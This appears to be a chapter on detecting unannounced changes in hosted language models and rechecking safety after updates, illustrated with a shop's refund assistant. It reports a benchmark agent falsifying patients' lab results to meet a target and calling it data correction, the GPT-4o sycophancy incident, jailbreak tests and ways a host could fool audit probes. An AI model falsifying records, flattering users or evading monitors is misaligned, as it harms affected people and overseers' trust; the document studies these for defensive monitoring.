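The scores were also disputed. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply to the study, argues that it found changes in behaviour, which fine-tuning alters all the time, but no loss of capability. The June model had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure. When Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, more than in March.

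The first version of the prime-number test contained only primes. When the reply added 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite", so neither was checking. In the revised paper, half the numbers are composite, and the March model still scores 84%. The two tests probably disagree because they used different composites. Those in the reply had no prime factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in 5 or an even digit. Answering "composite" for numbers with those endings and "prime" for the rest would also score about 84%. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that the score required little arithmetic.

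A change in how a model formats its answers can disrupt a shop as much as a lost capability. If the harness needs a bare number such as "60" and the model starts to write "$60.00 (full refund)", the payment fails even though the amount is right.

The most useful part of the study for monitoring may be a small control in which the researchers asked the same version of GPT-3.5 the same survey questions twice. The two runs gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this kind of control a null test and argues that anyone who reports "no change" should also state how large a change the test could have missed.

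Later work came closer to showing a silent change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-5's behaviour in conversations with troubled users changed dramatically between mid-August and early October, although the researchers used the same model name throughout. According to Kaplan, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed. The name was an alias, not a fixed snapshot, so OpenAI had not broken a promise to keep the model unchanged.

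### Comparing answers with earlier answers

Asking the same benchmark questions repeatedly can show whether the model behind a fixed name has changed, but this is expensive and discards most of the evidence, because correct answers score the same however they are worded. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

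Other methods ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, and so need no right answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had models continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, about ten times each. They collected the same number of continuations from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. Two continuations of one snippet are similar if they have the same token in many positions, so "your refund is approved" and "your refund is pending" match in three places out of four. The distance between the two sets is

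(average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B).

If the same model wrote the answers in sets A and B, an answer from A resembles those in B as much as it resembles the rest of A, and the distance between the sets is close to zero. In simulations, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time (the median across kinds of alteration).

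Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But differences in text are only a rough guide to quality, as they accounted for about 39% of the variation in how far endpoints' coding scores differed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

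The test can miss small changes and flag harmless ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that it usually missed coarser rounding of the weights in smaller models, and that different serving software could produce a large distance even when the model was the same. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *AgentProv*) added system prompts without changing the weights, as many hosts do, the test reported a different model in 67% of cases. Their own test gives a model several equivalent tools and records which one it picks, a choice that differs between models and depends less on the prompt. This test was wrong in 7% of cases.

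Those 67% were false alarms for an auditor who suspects a host of substituting a cheaper model. But the shop would want to know if its supplier had added hidden instructions, even if the model itself was the right one.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some suppliers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These contain far more information than one chosen word, and Chauvin and colleagues use them in a very cheap test:

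1. Send the model the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the logarithms of the top 5 to 20 probabilities.
2. Repeat this until there are, say, 24 replies, one an hour for a day. The figures vary a little from reply to reply because of rounding on busy servers.
3. Average the log probability of each token over the 24 replies. If a token is missing from a reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
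4. Do the same for a second day, take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average those differences.
5. Pool the 48 replies, divide them at random into two groups of 24 and recalculate the result. Repeat this many times. The share of random divisions that give at least as large a result is the *p*-value.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the list has three tokens. Their averages are −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 on Monday and −0.65, −1.05 and −3.30 on Tuesday. The absolute differences are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.30, with a mean of 0.20. If only 4 of 1,000 random divisions give a mean of 0.20 or more, the *p*-value is 0.004, and the model or something it runs on has probably changed.

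The letter "x" works even though it has nothing to do with refunds, because retraining or coarser rounding usually alters all of a model's weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt. In laboratory tests on small models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was much less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less.

### What the field data can and cannot show

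Chauvin and colleagues sent this prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints at ten suppliers. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, and OpenAI had no suspected changes. OpenAI's record covers 6.9 endpoint-years, so if changes happen at random, its true rate could be as high as about 0.4.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This is weaker evidence of carelessness by those models' hosts than it seems, because OpenAI, xAI and Azure made up only about a quarter of the tracking time. If every endpoint had changed equally often, the other companies would still have had about 27 of the changes.

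The researchers had no independent record of when changes had really happened. They asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The researchers also didn't test whether the changes harmed anyone. In one case the tokens looked different but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone had made a superficial change to the tokeniser.

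The method also depends on what the supplier allows. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests through that gateway for fewer than 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which makes each probe more expensive.

A successor, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026), works in the *black-box* setting, where the customer sees only text. To find prompts on which a model's top two tokens are almost tied, the researchers send many short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that get more than one answer. Near-ties are a nuisance when the shop wants repeatable decisions, but they help detect changes because even a tiny change to the model can break a tie and make one answer win every time.

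Each check sends five such prompts three times each. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged model has a 25% chance of giving the same token all three times. It repeats itself like this on all five prompts in only about 1 in 1,000 checks, whereas a model whose ties have all broken repeats itself on all five in every check.

The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the earlier rate, though these endpoints were cheaper and the period was short. This time there was some confirmation, because Together AI's public changelog shows that the company redirected calls for one Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January.

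The table compares the methods, assuming one round of prompts an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading to an altered model than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | What the customer needs | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | Right answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
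| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Near-tied prompts | Text at a temperature of zero | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The near-tie result comes from a larger set of models than the others, and the second study got better results from model equality testing (0.88 for $67) by setting the temperature to zero. Even so, the cheapest methods are also the most sensitive, though their results are harder to interpret. A fall in the algebra score at least suggests that the model has become worse at algebra, but the shop cannot tell from a shift in the probabilities after "x" whether customers will get the wrong refunds.

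### False alarms

An hourly test at the 1% significance level raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours when nothing has changed, or about 88 times a year. If real changes happen 0.86 times a year, 99 out of every 100 alarms will be false, and the people who receive them will soon stop checking them.

Checks on input data also raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days in which nothing changed. With 100 records a day, roughly the number of requests the refund assistant handles, the population stability index raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200 records a day, it did so on one or two days.

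The shop could demand a much smaller *p*-value, but to get one false alarm a year from an hourly test, it would have to set the limit at about 0.01%, and 1,000 random divisions can't measure a probability that small. In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the *p*-value with a stricter rule, reporting a change only if the average difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint and also exceeded 1.0. On a logarithmic scale, a difference of 1.0 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. This rule filters out most noise but also misses many real changes, so the single step of fine-tuning detected in the laboratory could easily have gone unreported in the field.

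A *CUSUM* chart (short for cumulative sum) is better at finding small changes that last. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the usual formula, which dates from the 1950s:

*U* today = max(0, *U* yesterday + *X* − *μ*₀ − *K*).

Here *X* is today's measurement, *μ*₀ is its normal average and *K* is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when *U* reaches a limit *H*. Suppose the assistant normally gets two of its daily test cases wrong, and the shop sets *K* to 1 and *H* to 5. If it gets 4, 5, 3 and 5 wrong on successive days, *U* starts at 0 and becomes 1, 3, 3 and then 5. The alarm sounds on the fourth day, although none of those days was very unusual.

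If the daily errors follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, this chart gives a false alarm about every six months. When the error rate doubles, the chart detects the change after five days on average. An alarm triggered by seven errors in one day gives false alarms about as often but takes nine days to detect the same change. Lowering *H* would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as the central problem of monitoring.

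Some tests remain valid however often someone checks them. They use an *e-process*, which works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the model has changed, at odds that give no expected profit if it hasn't. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) explains that if the model hasn't changed, the chance of the gambler ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. The shop can check every hour for years, because the 1% limit applies to the whole period rather than to each hour.

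*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built on this principle. It sends 800 short requests at a time and compares the answers with a baseline. In trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, different serving software or coarser rounding at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a host called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

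Every check uses the same baseline, so an unrepresentative baseline would make all later answers look suspicious. Some endpoints are also never stable. At one host, nearly every check of a particular model counted as a change. A customer can't usefully monitor such an endpoint for changes and might do better to find another host.

### Monitoring the refund assistant

No single check covers every part of the assistant, so the shop uses several. The numbers of cases and reviews here are illustrative.

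| Check | What it catches | Usual delay | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and tool errors on every request | Renamed fields, missing dates, failed calls | Minutes to hours | Engineer on call |
| Probes of the hosted model every hour | New weights, chips or serving software | One or two days | Assistant team |
| 50 stored refund cases every day | Different decisions on familiar claims | A day to a week | Assistant team |
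| Clerks' review of 20 random refunds a day | Wrong decisions on new kinds of claim | Days to weeks | Head of the refund desk |
| Reversed refunds, card disputes and confirmed fraud | Mistakes that got past the other checks | Weeks to months | Finance and data teams |

The harness already validates each call, so the first check only has to count the failures and group them by part. If the share of parcels with an "unknown" status jumps from 2% to 40% in an hour, the carrier's page has probably changed, and the engineer on call can send those claims to clerks. Recording the length of replies also helps. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 their prime-number questions in March and again in June, its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Counting characters would have revealed this change without anyone marking an answer.

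When the hourly probes raise an alarm, the assistant team should immediately run the stored cases and ask the supplier what happened. The alarm shouldn't stop refunds, because most changes to a model or its servers may be harmless. If the decisions are the same as before, the team notes the date and saves a new baseline.

The 50 stored cases go through the same harness and endpoint as real requests, with a dummy payment tool. Vasilyev (2026) used a similar routine in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, giving the same 55 items to five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days, and found three changes that left little or no trace in the chat window. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January on six days, and its judgments shifted on exactly those days. These were consumer chat services, which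 change more freely than a pinned model, but asking for the cutoff date in the daily run takes almost no extra effort.

In the study, answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day, most likely because Vasilyev shuffled the items each day. The shop should therefore keep everything about its daily run the same, including the order of the policy passages. It should also count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately. In Kaplan's experiments, a single overall score did not show a clear shift because the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

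The stored cases contain saved tracking pages, so they can't show whether the carrier has changed its site. To catch such changes, the daily run also looks up a few real parcels whose delivery dates the shop knows.

Only clerks can judge a kind of claim that the shop has never seen. They should decide each sampled case before looking at the assistant's decision, because people easily agree with an answer that is already on the screen. At 20 reviews a day, a fault that affects 1% of refunds has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 15 days. Doubling the number of clerks would only halve that time.

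### Outcomes that arrive late

The shop learns of some mistakes much sooner than others. A customer whose honest claim was refused may complain the same evening, and a clerk can reverse the decision within days. Fraud is usually discovered 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). A rise in reversed refusals is therefore a fairly early warning, but a low fraud figure for last month is almost no evidence that fraud was low, because much of it may not have been discovered yet.

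*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how a monitor is affected by delays in receiving the correct answers it uses to check a classifier's predictions. The simulated alarm sounds when the classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, drops by more than 5%. When the answers arrived immediately, the alarm sounded soon after precision began to fall. With a week's delay it lagged by several steps, and with a month's delay it never sounded in the simulated period. That last result is partly an effect of the set-up, because the delay took up 18 of the 20 steps.

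Until the true outcomes are known, some tools estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence. If it is 97% sure on average, they assume it is right 97% of the time. This works while the confidence scores are accurate. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), the estimates become biased under concept drift, usually by being too optimistic. A fraudster who has learned to imitate an honest claim gets a confident approval, so the estimate stays high while the shop loses money. The daily review is a better substitute because clerks can check a claim by asking for a photo or phoning the carrier.

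### When probes miss what customers see

A supplier could recognise a probe and treat it differently. The letter "x" sent every hour is easy to spot, and a cache, which stores answers for reuse, could return last month's reply even if the supplier has no intent to deceive. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could send unusual test queries to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one, and recommends tests that are hard to detect. Chauvin and colleagues think suppliers would be reluctant to do this, because customers would judge a discovered deception more harshly than an undisclosed update. The stored refund cases offer some protection at no extra cost, since they look like the shop's ordinary traffic. The shop can make them harder to recognise by replacing a few each week while keeping the rest the same for comparison.

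Probes can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. When Anthropic's servers began misrouting requests in 2025, 24 probes a day would have reached a wrong server about once every five days, and one odd reply barely changes the daily average. With sticky routing, which keeps sending a user's requests to the same server, the probes might never have reached a wrong one.

Customers may be the first to notice an unannounced change. In both incidents described in Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 postmortems, users complained before the company had diagnosed the problem. Users run into situations that nobody thought to test, such as an idle session or a long conversation on one faulty server.

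Complaints are less reliable as evidence of what caused a problem. One explanation for the complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 is that people noticed more of its limitations as they used it more. A busy sales week also brings more complaints even if the assistant has not got worse, so the shop should count complaints per 1,000 requests.

A complaint is most useful when an engineer can rerun the request behind it, so the complaint form should store the request number and the log should hold the model's full input. If a customer complains that the assistant no longer offers partial refunds for scratched toasters, the engineer runs that request ten times and compares the results with stored answers to similar earlier claims. If the assistant used to offer a partial refund nine times in ten and now does so two times in ten, the customer was right, and the engineer adds the request to the daily test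 cases.

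## Checking safety again after a change or in a new setting

Suppose that before launch the shop's engineers sent the refund assistant 500 messages designed to extract another customer's address, and none worked. They ran the test on one model snapshot, with one set of instructions and tools, and wrote every message in English. If the supplier retires the snapshot or the shop opens in Germany, the result no longer describes the system customers use.

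Safety evidence applies to a particular combination of model, harness, data, tools and users. If any of these changes, some results may still hold, but someone has to work out which. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating an update in the configuration that will be deployed, including the agent's memory, tool policies and workflows, because these can alter behaviour even when the model's weights stay the same.

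### What a supplier's safety report covers

The shop may be unable to match the supplier's own safety tests to the version it uses. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published safety measurements, and six compared the safety of successive versions. Only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had tested. It received only partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards.

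None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their calls was the one in the report. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers call names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't say in the report which snapshot produced the figures. Linking a report to a model is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a checksum of its contents. One person did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence, so a few scores may be debatable.

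A safety report on the exact model version in use would still not cover the rest of the system. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service doesn't apply the same filters. One service could therefore block a customer's description of a kettle burn that the other would let through.

### Deciding which checks to repeat

The shop can't repeat every safety check after every change, even though that would be the most cautious policy. The assistant's parts change faster than the shop can test them in full, and urgent security repairs would have to wait for testing. European product law doesn't require full retesting either. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, cites official guidance that a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product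 that a modification doesn't affect.

The incidents and experiments below show that safety checks may need repeating even when a change looks small or the new version scores as well as the old one on ordinary work. The shop needs a way to trace each change to the safety claims it could affect.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes such a method for robots. Each generation of a robot has a record of which checks someone ran against which component versions, and a rule marks the dependent checks as stale when those versions change. The shop could apply it like this:

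1. Write each safety claim so that a test could prove it wrong.
2. Record the evidence for the claim and the version of every part in use during the test.
3. For each part, ask whether some change to it could make the claim false while everything else stayed the same. If the answer is yes or "not sure", list the part as a dependency.
4. When a part changes, treat every claim that depends on it as unproven until someone reruns the test or writes down why the old result still applies.

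| Safety claim | What the shop relies on | Changes that make the evidence stale |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the price of the order | A rule in the harness | Harness code, payment tool |
| The assistant never gives out another customer's address | The model's judgement | Model, instructions, order-lookup tool, language |
| Hidden text on a web page can't trigger a payment | The model's judgement | Model, instructions, page fetcher, tool list |
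| Reports of an injury reach a clerk | The model and the supplier's safety filter | Model, filter, instructions, language |
| Honest customers in one region aren't refused more often than others | The fraud classifier | Training data, cut-off, carriers' status codes |

The limit on refunds still holds when the model changes because ordinary code enforces it. The shop can reduce its retesting by using code to enforce other claims as well. If the order-lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders, the model never receives another customer's address and can't reveal it.

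People forget dependencies, so the engineer should also rerun a few randomly chosen checks that the list says are unaffected. If one fails, the list is missing a link. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that differs from the usual ones, and proposes a simple statistic for the permanent set:

*D* = the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose a different type of outcome.

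For the shop, the types might be "pay", "refuse" and "send to a clerk". If 25 of 1,000 stored requests move from "send to a clerk" to "pay", *D* is 2.5%. The changes may be improvements, but an engineer should read all 25. *D* does not detect a change in the amount paid, such as $60 instead of $40, because both outcomes count as "pay".

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although the update had done well in most of the company's tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model too focused on pleasing users, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

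The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

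| Evidence before release | Result | Why it wasn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not stop the release | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | People may like being flattered |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight |

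OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. They knew that going ahead with the release would mean overruling uneasy testers, and OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call". It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

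Tracing dependencies would have helped only if someone had first listed "the model doesn't flatter people into bad decisions" as a claim to protect. The shop could make a similar mistake if it tuned the refund assistant to raise customer ratings. The assistant might learn to approve refunds it should refuse, which would raise ratings while increasing the shop's losses.

### Grok in July 2025

A few months later Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" had gone live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the update let an outdated instruction into the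 system prompt, which led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown* reports that the update was active for 16 hours. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That is true of what changed, but it doesn't follow that the model played no part. A different model might have ignored the instruction when it led to praise for Hitler. Testing the model without its harness could not have revealed the problem, and neither could reading the new instruction without running it. Someone had to try the two together on the kind of posts that Grok answered in public.

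So if the shop edits even one line of the instructions, the evidence for every claim that relies on the model's judgement becomes out of date.

### Harmless training data

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on new examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts the best-known early result on its safety effects, published by Qi and colleagues in 2024. They found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model gave more harmful answers on average after training on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and replies. Other researchers found that training on school mathematics problems also weakened Llama 2's safety. Another study concluded that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formatting tended to weaken safety the most.

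Those models are old, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filtering out harmful text offers little protection, because the examples that cause the damage contain nothing harmful. It discusses one explanation, that a model stays safe while its weights are within a certain region, and training for a new task can push them outside it.

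*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer harmful ones. The researchers wrote harmless requests that the model at first tended to refuse, then paired them with ordinary helpful answers. Many companies might consider such training an improvement, and the shop could do it without realising the risk. For example, its assistant might refuse to discuss a damaged kitchen knife because the message mentions a blade. Training it to answer such messages is sensible, but the engineers then need to test it on dangerous requests as well as complaints about knives.

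### Rounding a model's weights

Companies often shrink a model by *quantization*, which stores its weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy allows only 16 values for each weight and takes up about a quarter of the original's space. Companies that test such a copy usually check whether its answers are still good.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether models that still answer well after quantization are also still safe. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, answer quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, but the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 12 points. In a tenth, quality fell by slightly more than two points and the refusal rate by 11. The worst case was a small Llama model whose quality score rose by 8 points while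 its refusal rate fell by 68.

The format made a large difference. Seven of the 11 copies that used two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, had this hidden loss of safety. In milder formats with five or more bits, the refusal rate moved by less than 3 points. AI graders marked all the answers, though a second AI grader agreed with the first on 90% of a large sample and confirmed all ten cases. The quality measures mainly compared wording and meaning, so an 8-point rise doesn't show that the small Llama model became more useful.

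In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found smaller effects, and in both directions. Kaya registered the main tests in advance and compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. One test used *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In another, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply and let the model continue.

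| Model | Change when the reply had a compliant start | Change on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

The figures are changes in how often the model did what the prompt asked. Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant in the main tests. When people marked the responses, the Qwen2.5 rise was 19.4 points, with a wide interval from 6 to 33. The Llama copy complied with fewer jailbreaks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising danger.

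Kaya then changed the original weights by random amounts as large as the real rounding errors. The effects of these random changes averaged close to zero, while reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect. The direction of the shift therefore depended on the exact pattern of the rounding errors, not just their size. The widely used 4-bit format Q4_K_M shifted neither Llama nor Qwen2.5, and also caused little change in refusals in Kadadekar's tests.

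The two studies got different results for copies of Llama 3.2 3B compressed with AWQ. Kadadekar's copy refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original, but Kaya found no such loss in a copy made with different software and tested on different prompts. Knowing the compression method is evidently not enough to tell whether a model is still safe, so an organization that downloads a compressed model has to test that particular file.

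### Changes in serving software

A supplier can also save memory while a model is running by rounding the numbers in its *KV cache*. The serving software stores intermediate results there as the model reads a conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounds this cache instead of the weights and tests the effect with 320 harmful requests. A customer of a hosted model normally can't see whether the supplier is rounding the cache.

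Quantizing the models to 4 bits barely changed their average refusal rates. Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of the requests before and 73.1% after, and it complied with only 0.4% of those it had previously refused. Mistral 7B's rate fell slightly, from 35.6% to 33.4%, but it complied with 20.2% of the requests it had previously refused. It refused 114 requests before and 107 after, because it stopped refusing about 23 and started refusing about 16 others.

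Those 23 lost refusals don't show that Mistral became much less safe overall. In Kaya's study, even 8-bit copies with no clear change in their average were marked differently on 3% to 10% of prompts, because many replies were close to the line between refusing and complying. The changes still matter to a shop that has confirmed its assistant resists particular attacks, since some of those attacks may start to work again. The permanent test set should include every successful attack the engineers have found, and they should also compare the overall rates. At 2 bits, the overall rates are enough to show the loss of safety, as most of the tested models lost more than 70% of their refusals.

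### Successive versions of a model

A newer model may be more capable without being safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 situations where breaking a rule would help them reach a target. In one, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the 25 who did not and described this as correcting data errors.

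The current version of the study compares nine models with their predecessors. The share of runs with deliberate misconduct rose in four product families and fell in five, but only two changes, both increases, were clearly larger than chance would explain. The rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and 4.20, and from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Claude Opus went from one run with misconduct in 80 to none, which is too small a change to mean much. Gemini Pro's rate fell by almost 12 percentage points, which could still be chance, though its violations became less severe on average.

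Four AI models judged the runs, and no human checked their judgments. Suppliers have since released newer models. The situations were designed to tempt the agents, so the percentages don't predict how often an agent would misbehave in a shop. They are still a reason for the shop to include pressure in its own safety test. If managers want the assistant to close 90% of claims without a clerk, the test should include that target and some claims that the assistant can close only by changing a delivery date or ignoring an injury.

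A supplier can also change how it wants a model to behave. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (OpenAI, October 2026) describes five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The company retired much of the detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

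This revision doesn't change the weights of a snapshot that the shop has pinned, but it may affect later models. OpenAI could then count as an improvement a change that the shop considers a fault. For instance, a future model might make an exception to the refund policy for a customer who missed the deadline while in hospital. The shop has to decide whether it wants that, write its decision into its test cases, and check the next model against its own rule as well as OpenAI's.

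### Testing a new part in a new setting

Suppose the shop plans to adopt a new model and open in Germany in the same month. It has tested the new model on customers in its home country and the old model on German customers. The table gives illustrative rates of harmful errors, including the rate for the new model with German customers, which nobody has tested yet.

| | Home market | Germany |
|---|---|---|
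| Old model | 2% | 4% |
| New model | 1% | 9% |

At home, the new model lowers the rate by one point. With the old model, moving to Germany raises it by two. If the two effects simply added up, the new model in Germany would have a rate of

2% − 1% + 2% = 3%.

Multiplying the two effects gives an even lower estimate. The new model halves the rate and Germany doubles it, which leaves 2%. The actual rate is 9%, which only a test of the new model on German claims can reveal. Statisticians call the six-point gap between 9% and the earlier estimate of 3% an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other.

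An interaction like this could arise if the old model often sent German claims to a clerk because it had low confidence in how to handle them, while the new one follows instructions more literally. That would make the new model more accurate on claims from the shop's home country. But the model would also confidently apply the shop's home policy to German claims, and so refuse customers who have a right under German law to cancel their order.

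In Kaya's study, the effect of rounding Llama's weights to 4 bits depended on how the replies began. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy complied 10.3 percentage points less often than the original when each model wrote its whole reply. When Kaya started the replies to the same prompts with "Sure, here is", the difference shrank to 1.3 points, which could be chance. Anyone who had tested the copy only with that opening would have concluded that rounding made no difference.

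Li and colleagues found that the setting can greatly affect how often an agent commits misconduct. In two of their situations, an agent had to analyse experimental data, check whether the results met a statistical threshold and write a report. Misconduct occurred in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. Each figure rests on about two dozen runs, and the two situations probably differed in other details, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

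Hospitals have had the same problem with real systems. In Blum and colleagues' Swiss study, the mammography AI flagged nearly five times as many images from one make of machine as from another, so test results from the first make would have been a poor guide to how the AI behaved on the second.

To decide whether to launch, the shop needs only the result for the new model in Germany. If that result is bad, the other three help explain it. If the new model does well at home and the old one does acceptably in Germany, the engineer should look for something in the new model that clashes with German rules or language. German-speaking clerks should write the test messages, because translations of English complaints would miss how customers there describe a problem and which laws they cite.

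### What regulators require after a change

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI agree some updates with it in advance. It issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, on 18 August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally enforceable.

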